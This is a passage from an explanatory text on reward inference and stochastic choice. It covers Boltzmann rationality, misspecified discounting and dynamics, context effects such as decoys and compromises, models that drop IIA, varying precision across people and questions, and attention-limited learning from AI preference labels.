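Cao and colleagues prove more generally that, under maximum causal entropy, behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the behaviour can come from two experts who share a reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when the observer can adjust the values of the states in each environment, by amounts that differ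 between states, and still arrive at the same new reward in both. Cao and colleagues' result also holds for Boltzmann rationality, because the two models leave the same ambiguity about the reward, as Skalse and Abate show. When the method works, the two environments supply 2n(k − 1) frequencies to fit with nk − 1 numbers, which leaves n(k − 2) + 1 equations that the frequencies must satisfy. For the holidaymaker, the only equation is the rule about the product of the odds.

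The test no longer works if the reward can also depend on where an action leads. The holidaymaker might hate cancelled flights, and since the first environment had none, the observer can assign cancellations whatever reward fits the new choice frequencies. An experimenter who changes the environment therefore needs to say in advance which outcomes matter to the person.

### Precision and the unit of value

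Suppose the holidaymaker picks Cardiff over Bangkok 90 per cent of the time. The log-odds are log 9 = 2.20, and under Boltzmann rationality they equal β times the gap in value. The gap is therefore 2.20 if β is 1 and 1.10 if β is 2. The same holds for sequences of decisions, because doubling every reward doubles Q*, and halving β then leaves the choice probabilities as they were. An observer can infer only the product of β and the values from behaviour, so setting β to 1 just fixes the unit in which value is measured.

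If only the ranking matters, a wrong β does no harm. Skalse and Abate consider a person whose behaviour follows from their true reward by one rule, and an observer with unlimited data who infers that reward using a different rule. They call the observer's rule robust to this error if every reward the observer could infer is equivalent to the true one. Under the stricter of their two standards, equivalent rewards must rank all policies in the same order by expected discounted reward. They prove that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality meets this standard if the person is Boltzmann-rational with a different β, but not if the rule is wrong in any other way. For example, if the true β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, all the inferred values are twice as large as they should be, but the ranking is correct.

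This result requires the person's β to be the same in every state. β may depend on the person's reward function, so people with different goals can differ in how precisely they choose. But the result doesn't cover noise that varies from one of a person's choices to another, because the observer would then scale some value gaps more than others.

The looser standard requires only that the inferred reward have the same optimal policies as the true one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality meets this standard whenever the person takes every action with some probability and the best action most often. The crude chooser, who picks the better option nine times in ten however large the gap in value, satisfies this condition. The observer would identify the best action in every state but misjudge the gaps in value, and so might misrank policies that are not optimal. The train passenger who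 follows maximum causal entropy does not satisfy the condition, and an observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that the direct train has the higher value. The assumption that people choose perfectly is worse, because it is not robust to any error under either standard.

The unit does matter when the inferred reward is compared with a quantity measured separately. Suppose a booking assistant can switch the holidaymaker's trip from Bangkok to Cardiff, but its designers subtract 1.5 from its reward for each change it makes. If they assumed β = 1 when inferring the holidaymaker's values, the gain from switching is 2.20 and the assistant switches. If they assumed β = 2, the gain is 1.10 and it leaves the booking alone. The same choices by the holidaymaker fit both assumptions, so they can't be used to tell which assistant is right. Adding up several people's inferred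 rewards raises the same problem, because people with a higher β get more weight.

Choices that involve money can supply a unit for utility. If a £200 discount on Bangkok makes the holidaymaker pick each city half the time, Cardiff is worth £200 more to them, whatever β is. Their precision is then 2.20/200, or 0.011 per pound, and the designers can set the penalty in pounds too. This assumes that an extra pound is always worth the same to the holidaymaker.

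### Errors about discounting and the environment

An observer can also be wrong about γ or about where actions lead. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the resulting error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's γ is wrong by any amount, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, except in environments where actions never affect what happens next. The same is true if the observer is even slightly wrong about the probabilities of moving between states.

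In Skalse and Abate's example for discounting, an agent can go from a start to an end directly or through a midpoint. If the reward for going to the midpoint rises by 0.95x and the reward for continuing from there to the end falls by x, someone with γ = 0.95 counts the later loss as 0.95x. This cancels the gain, so their behaviour doesn't change. For an observer who uses γ = 0.94, the change makes the detour better by 0.01x. The detour gains 10 if x is 1,000 and loses 10 if x is −1,000, which may be enough to decide which route is better. The person behaves identically under both rewards, so the observer can't tell which is the true one. Skalse and Abate show that two such rewards can be as far as 1 apart, so whatever the observer infers must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

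A robot on a slippery grid illustrates errors about the environment. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for every move that ends further right and −1 for every move that ends further left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to go right on this grid yields an average reward of 1 under both functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so the robot behaves identically. On a grid where it never slips, the robot goes right under the first function and left under the second. An observer can't predict which way it would go there from its behaviour on the slippery grid, even knowing exactly how slippery that grid is.

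These are worst-case results, and small errors do this much damage only when rewards are extreme. In the discounting example, an error of 0.01 in γ shifted the value of the detour by 10 only because rewards of about 1,000 almost cancelled. If the robot slipped only 1 per cent of the time, the diagonals to the right would need a reward of 199 instead of 2. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limits on the possible rewards could rule out such cases. For example, if only one step in the environment carries a reward, a wrong γ no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the observer has to know that the true reward falls within those limits. Without that knowledge, the theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that the typical error is large.

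People's discounting may cause larger errors, because it doesn't seem to follow any constant γ. Experiments suggest that it is closer to hyperbolic, with a reward t steps away counting for 1/(1 + kt) of its size, for some positive k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone with k = 1 who can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30). Going home at any point is worth 0. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

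An observer who assumes a constant γ, and knows that going home is worth 0, can explain this behaviour only by concluding that the person enjoys paying for a membership they don't use. Knowing the correct discounting rule would prevent that mistake, but Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of someone who discounts in this way is not, in general, enough to identify the best policy for them.

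## When adding an option changes the odds between the others

In 1960, a year after Luce published the choice axiom, the economist Gérard Debreu reviewed Luce's book and described a case in which the axiom makes an implausible prediction. A listener chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony 60 per cent of the time. A second recording of the same symphony, under another conductor, appeals to the listener exactly as much as the first. Luce's model gives the three recordings weights of 3, 2 and 2, so adding the second Beethoven recording reduces Debussy's share to 3/7, or 43 per cent, and the listener would now usually choose Beethoven.

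The better-known version uses buses instead of records. *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, by Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, traces it to McFadden's work of 1974. A commuter takes the car half the time and a blue bus half the time. The company then adds a red bus, and the commuter doesn't care about colour. In Luce's model, the odds between the car and the blue bus stay even. The odds between the two buses are also even, so the commuter takes each of the three a third of the time. The model therefore predicts that adding the red bus cuts car journeys by a third, whereas one would expect the car to keep its half and the buses to get a quarter each.

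The same error affects the utilities an analyst infers. If utility is the logarithm of the weight, the odds in a choice between only the car and the blue bus imply that the two have the same utility. The menu with both buses gives the car odds of 2 to 1 over the blue bus, which implies a gap of log 2, or 0.69. With ten colours of bus the gap would be log 10, or 2.30, although the commuter likes cars and buses as much as before. The inferred order can also change. In an example from Gul and colleagues, a traveller offered one bus and a train picks the bus 60 per cent of the time, whatever its colour. With three colours of bus on offer, each gets 20 per cent and the train gets 40, so the train appears to have a higher utility than any bus. An analyst who saw only one of these menus could not detect the error, because a Luce model can always fit a single menu perfectly.

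Changing the noise distribution does not help. If the car and the two buses have equal scores, and the noise for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, the model must give each a probability of one third because it treats all three identically.

Leonard Savage's example from the same period uses only choices between two options. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child nearly always chooses a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one, but adding the bell doesn't settle the choice between bicycle and pony. If the child chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 99 times in 100, and chooses the plain bicycle and the pony equally often, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the child will also choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony 99 times in 100.

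### Similar options

In a similarity effect, a new option takes proportionally more from the options it resembles than from the rest. This breaks IIA but is compatible with random utility. Suppose the commuter prefers the car to both buses on half of all days, prefers both buses to the car on the other half, and is equally likely to prefer either colour of bus on any day. The car then gets half the choices whether there is one bus or two. The noise in the two buses' utilities is correlated, because whatever makes the blue bus unattractive on a given morning, such as rain at the bus stop, makes the red bus unattractive too.

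*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) cites a 1963 study of choices among gambles in which adding options changed the odds between the others, contrary to Luce's model. Regularity still held, meaning that adding an option did not make any existing option more likely to be chosen. Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted.

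### Decoys

Huber and colleagues set out to refute it. They offered 153 business students two or three options in each of six product classes, including beers, cars and lotteries, and described every option by two attributes. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A third beer, the decoy, cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The first beer dominates the decoy because it has a higher rating at the same price, but the second does not because it costs more. An attraction effect occurs when adding such a decoy raises the share of people who choose the option that dominates it, here the first beer.

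Huber and colleagues compared groups of students who saw different menus. They found that the decoy raised the dominating option's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, with increases in 18 of 24 comparisons. Decoys that were worse on the dominating option's weaker attribute, like the beer rated 40, raised its share by 13 points, while those that were worse only on its stronger attribute raised it by 4.

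When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the effect was much smaller. They chose the dominating option 56 per cent of the time with the decoy and 53 per cent without it. In 69 cases a student took that option only when the decoy was present, and in 48 cases only when it was absent, a marginally significant difference. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had simply repeated their earlier answers.

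If adding an option to a menu raises the share of an existing option, the choices violate regularity, which rules out every random utility model, including those with correlated noise. This holds even when choices are pooled across people, provided the groups who see each menu are alike. Pooling people who each satisfy IIA can produce shares that violate it, but the average probability of choosing an option can't rise if no individual's probability does.

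### Compromises

An option can also gain from being in the middle. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose among products that traded one attribute against another, such as price against picture quality. On average, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher when it lay between two others than when it was at one end of the range. Of the 11 differences, 9 were statistically significant.

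A compromise effect breaks IIA whenever adding an extreme option improves the middle option's odds against the other original option. It breaks regularity only if the middle option's share of all choices rises above its share in the pair. Simonson points out that theory does not determine whether this happens, because the new option also takes some choices from its neighbour. Suppose B and C split the choices evenly, and adding an extreme option D next to C gives B 35 per cent, C 45 per cent and D 20 per cent. C's odds against B have improved from 1 to 9/7, but neither B's share nor C's has risen, so random utility can accommodate the change. However, it requires the chooser to rank D first, B second and C last on 15 per cent of occasions, which is odd because C lies between the other two.

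Simonson's television data fall just short of refuting random utility. The $350 set got 51 per cent of choices when a $503 set made it the middle option, and the $299 set got 48 per cent when a $146 set made it the middle option. Under regularity, each must do at least as well when only the $350 and $299 sets are offered. Those minimum shares total 99 per cent, just under the 100 per cent that the two shares must add up to.

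Simonson's experiment with calculator batteries does refute random utility models. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2 per cent chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 per cent chance. Some also saw a 10-hour battery that they could not choose, and 66 per cent of them took the 12-hour battery. Others saw an unavailable 16-hour battery instead, and only 40 per cent of them took the 12-hour one. Both groups could choose from the same two batteries, so a random utility model must give the same shares for each group. Simonson had printed the range of each attribute across the market, so students did not need the extra battery to learn what was normal for the product.

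### How often regularity fails

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that decoys work mainly when numbers describe every attribute. In one of their experiments, 791 people chose between a 73 per cent chance of $12 and a 28 per cent chance of $33. The decoy was a 28 per cent chance of $30. When people read the probabilities as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21 to 37 per cent. When they saw the probabilities as shaded areas on a wheel, the share was 34 per cent without the decoy and 35 per cent with it.

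Across 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five that used only numbers and in two of the five that added pictures or verbal descriptions. They found none in 27 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs or otherwise judged at least one attribute for themselves. Those 27 included failed attempts to repeat five published results with realistic products.

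One of the four successes is doubtful evidence against regularity. In an online survey of 4,033 people, the share choosing the television that dominated the decoy fell from 29 to 28 per cent when the decoy was added. The share rose only after Frederick and colleagues assumed that everyone who picked the decoy was answering at random, and removed an equal number of answers from each of the other options.

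Regularity can also fail without an attraction effect. When Frederick and colleagues added an unappealingly named spring water to a choice between two bottled waters, the share of the water it resembled fell from 70 to 52 per cent. Only 2 per cent chose the new water, so the share of the other original water rose from 30 to about 46 per cent. This is the reverse of an attraction effect, but random utility models also rule it out.

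Critics replied that some decoys, such as a mouldy orange, were repellent, and that people may not have noticed that one option dominated another. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), by Rath and colleagues, discusses a later experiment with films, designed to meet such objections, that still found an effect of zero. Rath and colleagues suspect that the film decoys were not truly dominated, as dominance is hard to guarantee when tastes in films differ.

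*Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 such effects and found that most still involved hypothetical choices. This matters because, in the studies it cites, real payment strengthened the attraction effect and mostly weakened the compromise effect. Sales records are more realistic than experiments but less controlled. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025) found that British wine buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, and that frequent buyers showed this bias much less. But such wines are good value anyway, so their popularity is weaker evidence against regularity than a shift in choices after a randomised change of menu would be.

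The broadest summary is *Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023), a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations. Similarity, attraction and compromise effects all reliably changed the relative shares of the original options, which violates IIA. Attraction and compromise effects only weakly influenced absolute shares, which regularity restricts. Cai and Pleskac add that nearly all the studies arranged the options' attributes in one particular way, so the results may not carry over to other menus. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe a direct test with a similar result. It checked all the Block–Marschak conditions at once on choices from every menu, and found strong evidence against random utility for only 4 of 141 people.

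IIA is therefore a much less safe assumption than random utility. Random utility also fails, but most clearly on menus designed to make one option look good beside another.

### What the repairs cost

Several models keep random utility but drop IIA. With three options, Luce's model implies three equations that the choice probabilities from the pairs and the full menu must satisfy. Each of the models without IIA imposes fewer equations.

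The nested logit model puts similar options into groups, or nests. With the two buses in one nest and the car on its own,

p(car) = e^u(car) / [ e^u(car) + (e^(u(blue)/λ) + e^(u(red)/λ))^λ ].

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the options in the nest are more alike. If all three options have the same utility, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ). This share is a third when λ is 1, where the model reduces to Luce's, 41 per cent when λ is 0.5, and close to a half when λ is near 0. The model also handles Savage's example, because it divides utility gaps within a nest by λ. If the bell adds 0.1 to utility and λ is 0.02, the child chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 99 per cent of the time, and over a pony as attractive as the plain bicycle 52 per cent of the time.

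With three options, the extra parameter leaves two equations that the choice probabilities must satisfy. For example, the odds between the two buses must be the same with and without the car. But the researcher has to choose the nests, and can explain away many failures by choosing them after seeing the data.

Correlated probit returns to Thurstone's full law, in which the noise is normal and can be correlated across options. Jerry Hausman and David Wise developed a version in 1978. Suppose all three options have equal scores and noise variances, the noise on the two buses has a correlation of 0.9, and the noise on the car is independent of both. The car is then chosen 45 per cent of the time. No one has to sort the options into nests, but the variances and correlations add two free numbers to those in Luce's model, leaving only one equation to test with three options.

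Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972) describes choice as a procedure instead of specifying a distribution of noise. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. If "is a car" and "is a bus" have equal weight and colours have very little, people choose the car about half the time and the buses share the rest. The procedure also explains why people hardly ever choose a decoy, which has no desirable aspect that the dominating option lacks. It can't explain why adding the decoy would make people choose the dominating option more often, since Tversky proved that the model is a random utility model.

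Under the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, the chooser first picks one of the attributes present on the menu, with probability proportional to its value, and then picks among the options that have it, with probability proportional to how strongly they have it. In their example, airline r flies to two equally attractive destinations, s flies only to the first and t only to the second. When only r and s are available, the traveller picks each destination half the time. Only r flies to the second, and the traveller is equally likely to choose either airline for the first, so the probability of choosing r is 3/4. It is also 3/4 when only r and t are available, but falls to 1/2 when all three are, where Luce's model would predict 3/5.

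Elimination by aspects can't produce these figures. Shmuel Sattath and Tversky proved in 1976 that under this model, an option's share of a three-option menu is at least the product of its shares in the two pairs that include it, which here is 9/16. The attribute rule has no such limit. Gul and colleagues prove that attribute rules can approximate any random utility model arbitrarily closely, so if the researcher can choose the attributes freely, the rule excludes practically nothing that random utility allows.

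| Model | Free numbers, three options | Equations left | Fits the two buses | Fits an attraction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce | 2 | 3 | no | no |
| Nested logit, one nest | 3 | 2 | yes | no |
| Correlated probit | 4 | 1 | yes | no |
| Elimination by aspects | 5 | 0 | yes | no |
| Attribute rule | depends on the attributes | 0 | yes | no |

The models in the last two rows still impose inequalities, such as regularity. When there are four options, elimination by aspects also imposes four equations.

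To fit an attraction effect, a model must let an option's utility depend on the menu. Simonson did this by adding bonuses to the utilities in a Luce model. Dominating another option on the menu added 1.17 to an option's utility, multiplying its odds by about 3.2, and being the compromise added 0.63, multiplying them by about 1.9. Such a model remains testable if the bonuses must be the same for beers, cars and everything else. If the researcher can set a separate utility for each option on each menu, any choice frequencies will fit, for the same reason that Maurice's choices fit a ranking once "home" counts as two options.

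### When constant odds are a reasonable approximation

Debreu's objection is weakest when the options have little in common. The attribute rule reduces to Luce's model when no two options share an attribute. A menu of a car, a train and a bicycle comes closer to this case than a menu with two buses, although someone who hates parking might still like the train and the bicycle for the same reason.

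A fuller description of the options and the people choosing can also restore constant odds. Suppose half of all commuters pick the car over either bus nine times in ten, the other half pick either bus over the car nine times in ten, and every commuter follows Luce's model. When only the car and the blue bus are available, the car's share is 50 per cent. Adding the red bus reduces it to 82 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second, or 44 per cent overall. A single Luce model for everyone would predict 33 per cent. A model that records each commuter's attitude to buses predicts the correct share with Luce's formula, because differences in that attitude made the two buses' appeal rise and fall together.

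Commuters don't care about the colour of a bus, however the options are described, so a modeller has to merge true duplicates into one option or put them in a nest. When the options aren't true duplicates, the error may be small enough to ignore, as it was for the breakfast-cereal sales, where mixed logit predicted hardly better than a Luce model.

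## When the amount of noise varies between people, questions and stakes

Boltzmann rationality with a constant β assumes that a given gap in value always produces the same log-odds of choosing the higher-valued option. Under this assumption, the holidaymaker picks Cardiff over Bangkok equally often whether they have spent a week reading guidebooks or are filling in a survey on a bus. The odds must also be the same for any other pair of options with the same gap in value, however hard the options are to compare and however much money depends on the choice. If a researcher pools several people's choices, the same gap must produce the same odds for every person.

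A researcher who assumes the wrong value for a constant β will still infer the correct ranking, but one who assumes β is constant when it varies will mistake differences in noise for differences in value.

### How much precision varies

Comparing people's precision is hard because the effects estimated by a logit model shrink as the noise grows. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned that marketing researchers generally overlooked this. Suppose the travellers in two surveys would all pay £20 to shorten a flight by an hour, but those in the second survey answer half as precisely. The estimated effects of a pound and of an hour will both be half as large in the second survey, so its travellers will seem to care less about both money and time. The ratio of the two effects is still £20 an hour, so comparing ratios avoids the mistake.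 But choices alone can't show whether the second group is noisier or has weaker preferences about everything. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, use two choice experiments to show that reported estimates can depend on which arbitrary unit the researcher picks.

The difficulty disappears when the experimenter knows the true gap. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Each extra step of difference between the bars raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.45 for the least precise person and by 2.70 for the most precise. These slopes reflect eyesight as well as effort, and correspond to about 61 and 94 per cent correct when the bars differ by one step.

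Precision also depends on what people have to do. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, asked seven people to teach a robot which squares of a grid to visit, either by steering it with slippery controls or by choosing between two routes. The experimenters knew the reward each person was trying to convey, so they could estimate β separately for steering and for choosing. Using the estimated β instead of a default of 1 made the robot better at learning from steering, but it made little difference for route choices, which people got almost entirely right.

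Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a is better than b by 1 and the person's β is 0.5, so they pick b 38 per cent of the time. An observer knows that one option is better by 1 but not which. Each choice of b multiplies the observer's odds in favour of b by e^β, which is 1.6 with the right β and 148 if the observer assumes a β of 5. Over many answers, the correct choices outnumber the mistakes and the observer ranks the options correctly, but in these experiments the robot often had only five answers to learn from.

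Economists who pool different people's choices between gambles must assume something about how people differ. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested several such assumptions using the common ratio effect, in which people who prefer a sure prize to a larger prize that is only likely often switch to the larger one when the chances of both shrink in the same proportion. They rejected all of these assumptions, although the model for pooled data depended on them for its power.

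### Pooling people who differ only in precision

Suppose two people agree that a is worth 2, b is worth 1 and c is worth 0, but one has a β of 0.5 and the other a β of 4. Each answers half of the questions about every pair.

| Gap in utility | β = 0.5 | β = 4 | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a over b, or b over c) | 62.2% | 98.2% | 80.2% | 1.40 |
| 2 (a over c) | 73.1% | 99.97% | 86.5% | 1.86 |

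Under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling the gap must double the log-odds, so the second figure should be 2.80, or 94 per cent. The cycle sum is 1.40 + 1.40 − 1.86 = 0.94 instead of zero. With about 190 choices from each pair, a researcher would have an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the model at the 5 per cent level. Yet each person satisfies the model exactly, with the same utilities. The more precise person is already almost always right when the gap is 1, so widening it can substantially improve only the other person's choices.

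The pooled choices still give the right ranking as long as the same mix of people judges every pair. The pooled probability then rises with the utility gap, so the choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and a link function that flattens out sooner than the logistic curve would fit them perfectly. If the careful person judged some pairs and the careless one judged others, the ranking could be wrong too.

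The obvious solution is to estimate a β for each person. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this with a scale from 1 for a reliable worker, through 0 for random clicking, to −1 for someone who systematically gives the opposite answer, and fixes the unit of value by convention. Its larger dataset has 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. The method ordered 79.21 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01 per cent for plain Bradley–Terry. For 11,763 judgements of which text was harder to read, the figures were 69.59 and 68.04 per cent.

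The people who built the faces dataset had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age differences, so the tiny gain on faces does not mean that the workers were equally careful. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44 per cent of the workforce, plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate and the models with a β for each worker held up best.

Allowing negative values of β brings back an old ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every worker's β and of every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes this problem in its review of such models. To resolve it, the researcher has to assume that most workers are trying to give the right answer, which serves the same purpose as ruling out Filan's perfectly bad chooser.

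Known payments can reveal each person's precision without a test on known answers, just as the discount on Bangkok revealed the holidaymaker's. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) includes such payments in its model, although its main analysis sets β to 1 for everyone. This assumption would be right if people thought longer about questions they found harder, but the paper notes that they may find this difficult in practice.

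### Why very cautious people can look careless

A constant β also has odd consequences for choices about risk. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) considers a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10 per cent chance and $1 otherwise. It uses a standard formula in which m dollars have utility m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), or log m when ω is 1, and a higher ω means greater aversion to risk. Anyone with ω above about 0.19 prefers the sure $5. With independent noise of constant size, the probability of choosing the gamble falls as ω rises to 0.75. Above 0.75 it increases with ω, although one would expect more risk-averse people to gamble less often.

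This happens because the utility function becomes so flat above $1 as ω rises that the difference in utility between the gamble and the sure payment shrinks towards zero. The noise stays the same size, so an extremely cautious person chooses almost at random. The first two columns of the table show the resulting shares for β = 1, and the last two show the two remedies economists have proposed.

| ω | Constant noise | Constant noise, all prizes × 10 | Random parameter | Contextual utility |
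|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | over 99% | 59% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 35% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 9% | 24% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 48% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 44% | 50% | under 1% | 1% |

If someone takes the gamble 33 per cent of the time, a researcher can't tell whether that person's ω is 2 or about 0.32. When β = 1, no value of ω produces a share much below 22 per cent, so the model can't account for a person who gambles one time in ten.

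Multiplying every prize by ten multiplies the utility gap between two options by 10^(1−ω). The gap roughly triples for someone with an ω of 0.5 and shrinks to a tenth for someone with an ω of 2. Assuming a constant β therefore means assuming that higher stakes make choices less noisy when ω is below 1 and noisier when ω is above 1.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem arises for any two gambles where less cautious people prefer one and more cautious people prefer the other. With this utility formula or the other common one, and any noise that is independent and identically distributed across options, there is a level of risk aversion beyond which the model predicts that more cautious people choose the riskier gamble more often.

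The proposed remedy is a random-parameter model, in which a person's ω varies randomly from one choice to the next and they pick whichever option is better at that value. The probability of gambling is the chance that ω falls below 0.19, which can only decline as the person's typical ω rises. (The table uses logistic noise with a precision of 2.) Using choices from 253 people in an earlier experiment, the estimated average ω was 0.66 with constant noise and 0.75 with the random-parameter model. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

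The random-parameter model gives a person no chance of choosing an option that is worse at every value of ω, such as $5 for certain when $6 for certain is available. A single accidental choice of the worse option would refute the model, so in practice a researcher needs to allow for some further noise.

*Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2008) proposed the other remedy, contextual utility. In this model, the chooser judges the difference in utility between two gambles relative to the range in utility between the best and worst outcomes in the pair. The gamble lies 10 per cent of the way from $1 to $60 whatever the person's ω. The sure $5 lies 28 per cent of the way for someone with an ω of 0.75, and 81 per cent of the way for someone with an ω of 2. The sure payment's advantage therefore grows with ω, and multiplying all the prizes by the same number does not change it. (The table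 uses a precision of 5.) In one well-known set of choices between gambles, Wilcox found that contextual utility fitted at least as well as its rivals and predicted new choices especially well. However, Apesteguia and Ballester show that it does not solve the problem for gambles with more than three possible outcomes.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, question whether safer choices must always become more frequent as risk aversion rises. They imagine adding a little risk to a gamble's best prizes while leaving its worst prize unchanged. An extremely cautious person looks only at the worst prize and barely cares which version they get, so they might well choose almost at random. This argument does not apply to the sure $5, because the worst outcomes there differ ($5 and $1). Keffert and Schweizer do share the concern about adding noise to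 expected utilities. When they assumed that everyone had the same amount of noise, their estimates of individual risk aversion fell in a narrow range. Estimating the noise separately for each person brought the estimates mostly into line with those from the random-parameter model.

Sometimes the choice of noise model matters much less. In *Does the Stochastic Specification Matter?*, Mari (2017) used five noise models to simulate people dividing money between two risky outcomes, then fitted each model to each set of data. Average estimates of risk aversion were close to the truth even under the wrong model, but estimates of precision were often far off. With 41 questions per person, the true noise model fitted best in only 21 of 40 cases. However, the five models closely resembled one another, and the utility gap didn't vanish in any of them, because the simulated people chose an amount instead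 of picking one of two options.

### Questions that are harder to judge

Precision can vary between questions even if everyone is equally careful. Suppose three chatbot answers have true utilities of 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. Answer a is long and technical, so people judge a against c with a β of 0.25. They judge b against c with a β of 2, and nobody compares a with b. The log-odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for a over c and 2 × 1 = 2 for b over c. A Bradley–Terry model with c's score fixed at zero therefore gives a a score of 0.5 and b a score of 2. It wrongly ranks b above a and predicts that people would pick b over a 82 per cent of the time.

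The model fits these data perfectly despite the mistake, because the two pairs form no loop. Collecting more answers about the same pairs would only make the wrong scores more precise. Comparing a directly with b would reveal the mistake. If people judged that pair with a β of 1, they would pick a 73 per cent of the time, and the cycle sum would be 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5.

Comparing every pair reveals the problem but may not fix it. Xing gives an example with the same utilities in which people pick the better answer more often than not in every pair. In one version, they pick a over b 60 per cent of the time, a over c 60 per cent and b over c 88 per cent. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, a wins about 120 times and b about 128, because b beats c so often. The fitted scores are 0.98 for a, 1.11 for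 b and 0 for c, so the model ranks b above a although most people prefer a to b.

### Reward learning with limited attention

Xing builds these differences into a model of how people label AI outputs. For each pair of answers,

log-odds = default + attention × reward gap.

The reward gap is the difference the person would see after considering everything relevant. Attention is a multiplier of zero or more that plays the role of β and can differ from pair to pair. The default is a pull towards one answer that does not depend on attention to the reward, such as a habit of picking the first answer or the longer one. The theory of rational inattention motivates the formula. In this theory, people weigh the benefit of examining something more closely against the effort, so attention is low where the relevant facts are hard to check.

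A pair that splits people evenly may contain two equally good answers, or one answer with a serious flaw that hardly anyone notices. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Suppose a researcher knows the attention multiplier and knows that one answer is better by 1, but not which one. To identify the better answer with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, Xing's lower bound is 4 labels when attention is 1 and 325 when it is 0.1.

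The loop test for Luce's model applies here too. Scores can reproduce the log-odds if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. The log-odds pass this test when attention is constant and there are no defaults, and they generally fail it when attention varies between pairs. But they also pass with some defaults. If people lean towards concise answers by an amount that depends only on each answer's length, the lean adds a fixed bonus to each answer's score. The log-odds then still sum to zero around every loop, but the scores measure a mixture of reward and brevity.

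Xing checked the loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. The analysis left out ties and covered 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where Bradley–Terry was true (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and it became weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. It is also poor evidence about attention in particular, because the votes pool many people and prompts, and pooling alone can produce non-zero cycle sums.

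More seriously, choices can't separate the three parts of the formula. Suppose people pick a over b 60 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of about 0.4. This could mean that a is better by 0.4 and attention is 1, that a is better by 4 and attention is 0.1, or that b is better by 1, attention is 1 and a default of 1.4 pulls people towards a. Xing's proof extends this to any number of answers. For any rewards and attention levels, we can multiply each reward gap by the attention for that pair and call the rest of the log-odds the default. The result fits the data exactly, so neither more labels nor a larger reward model can distinguish the explanations.

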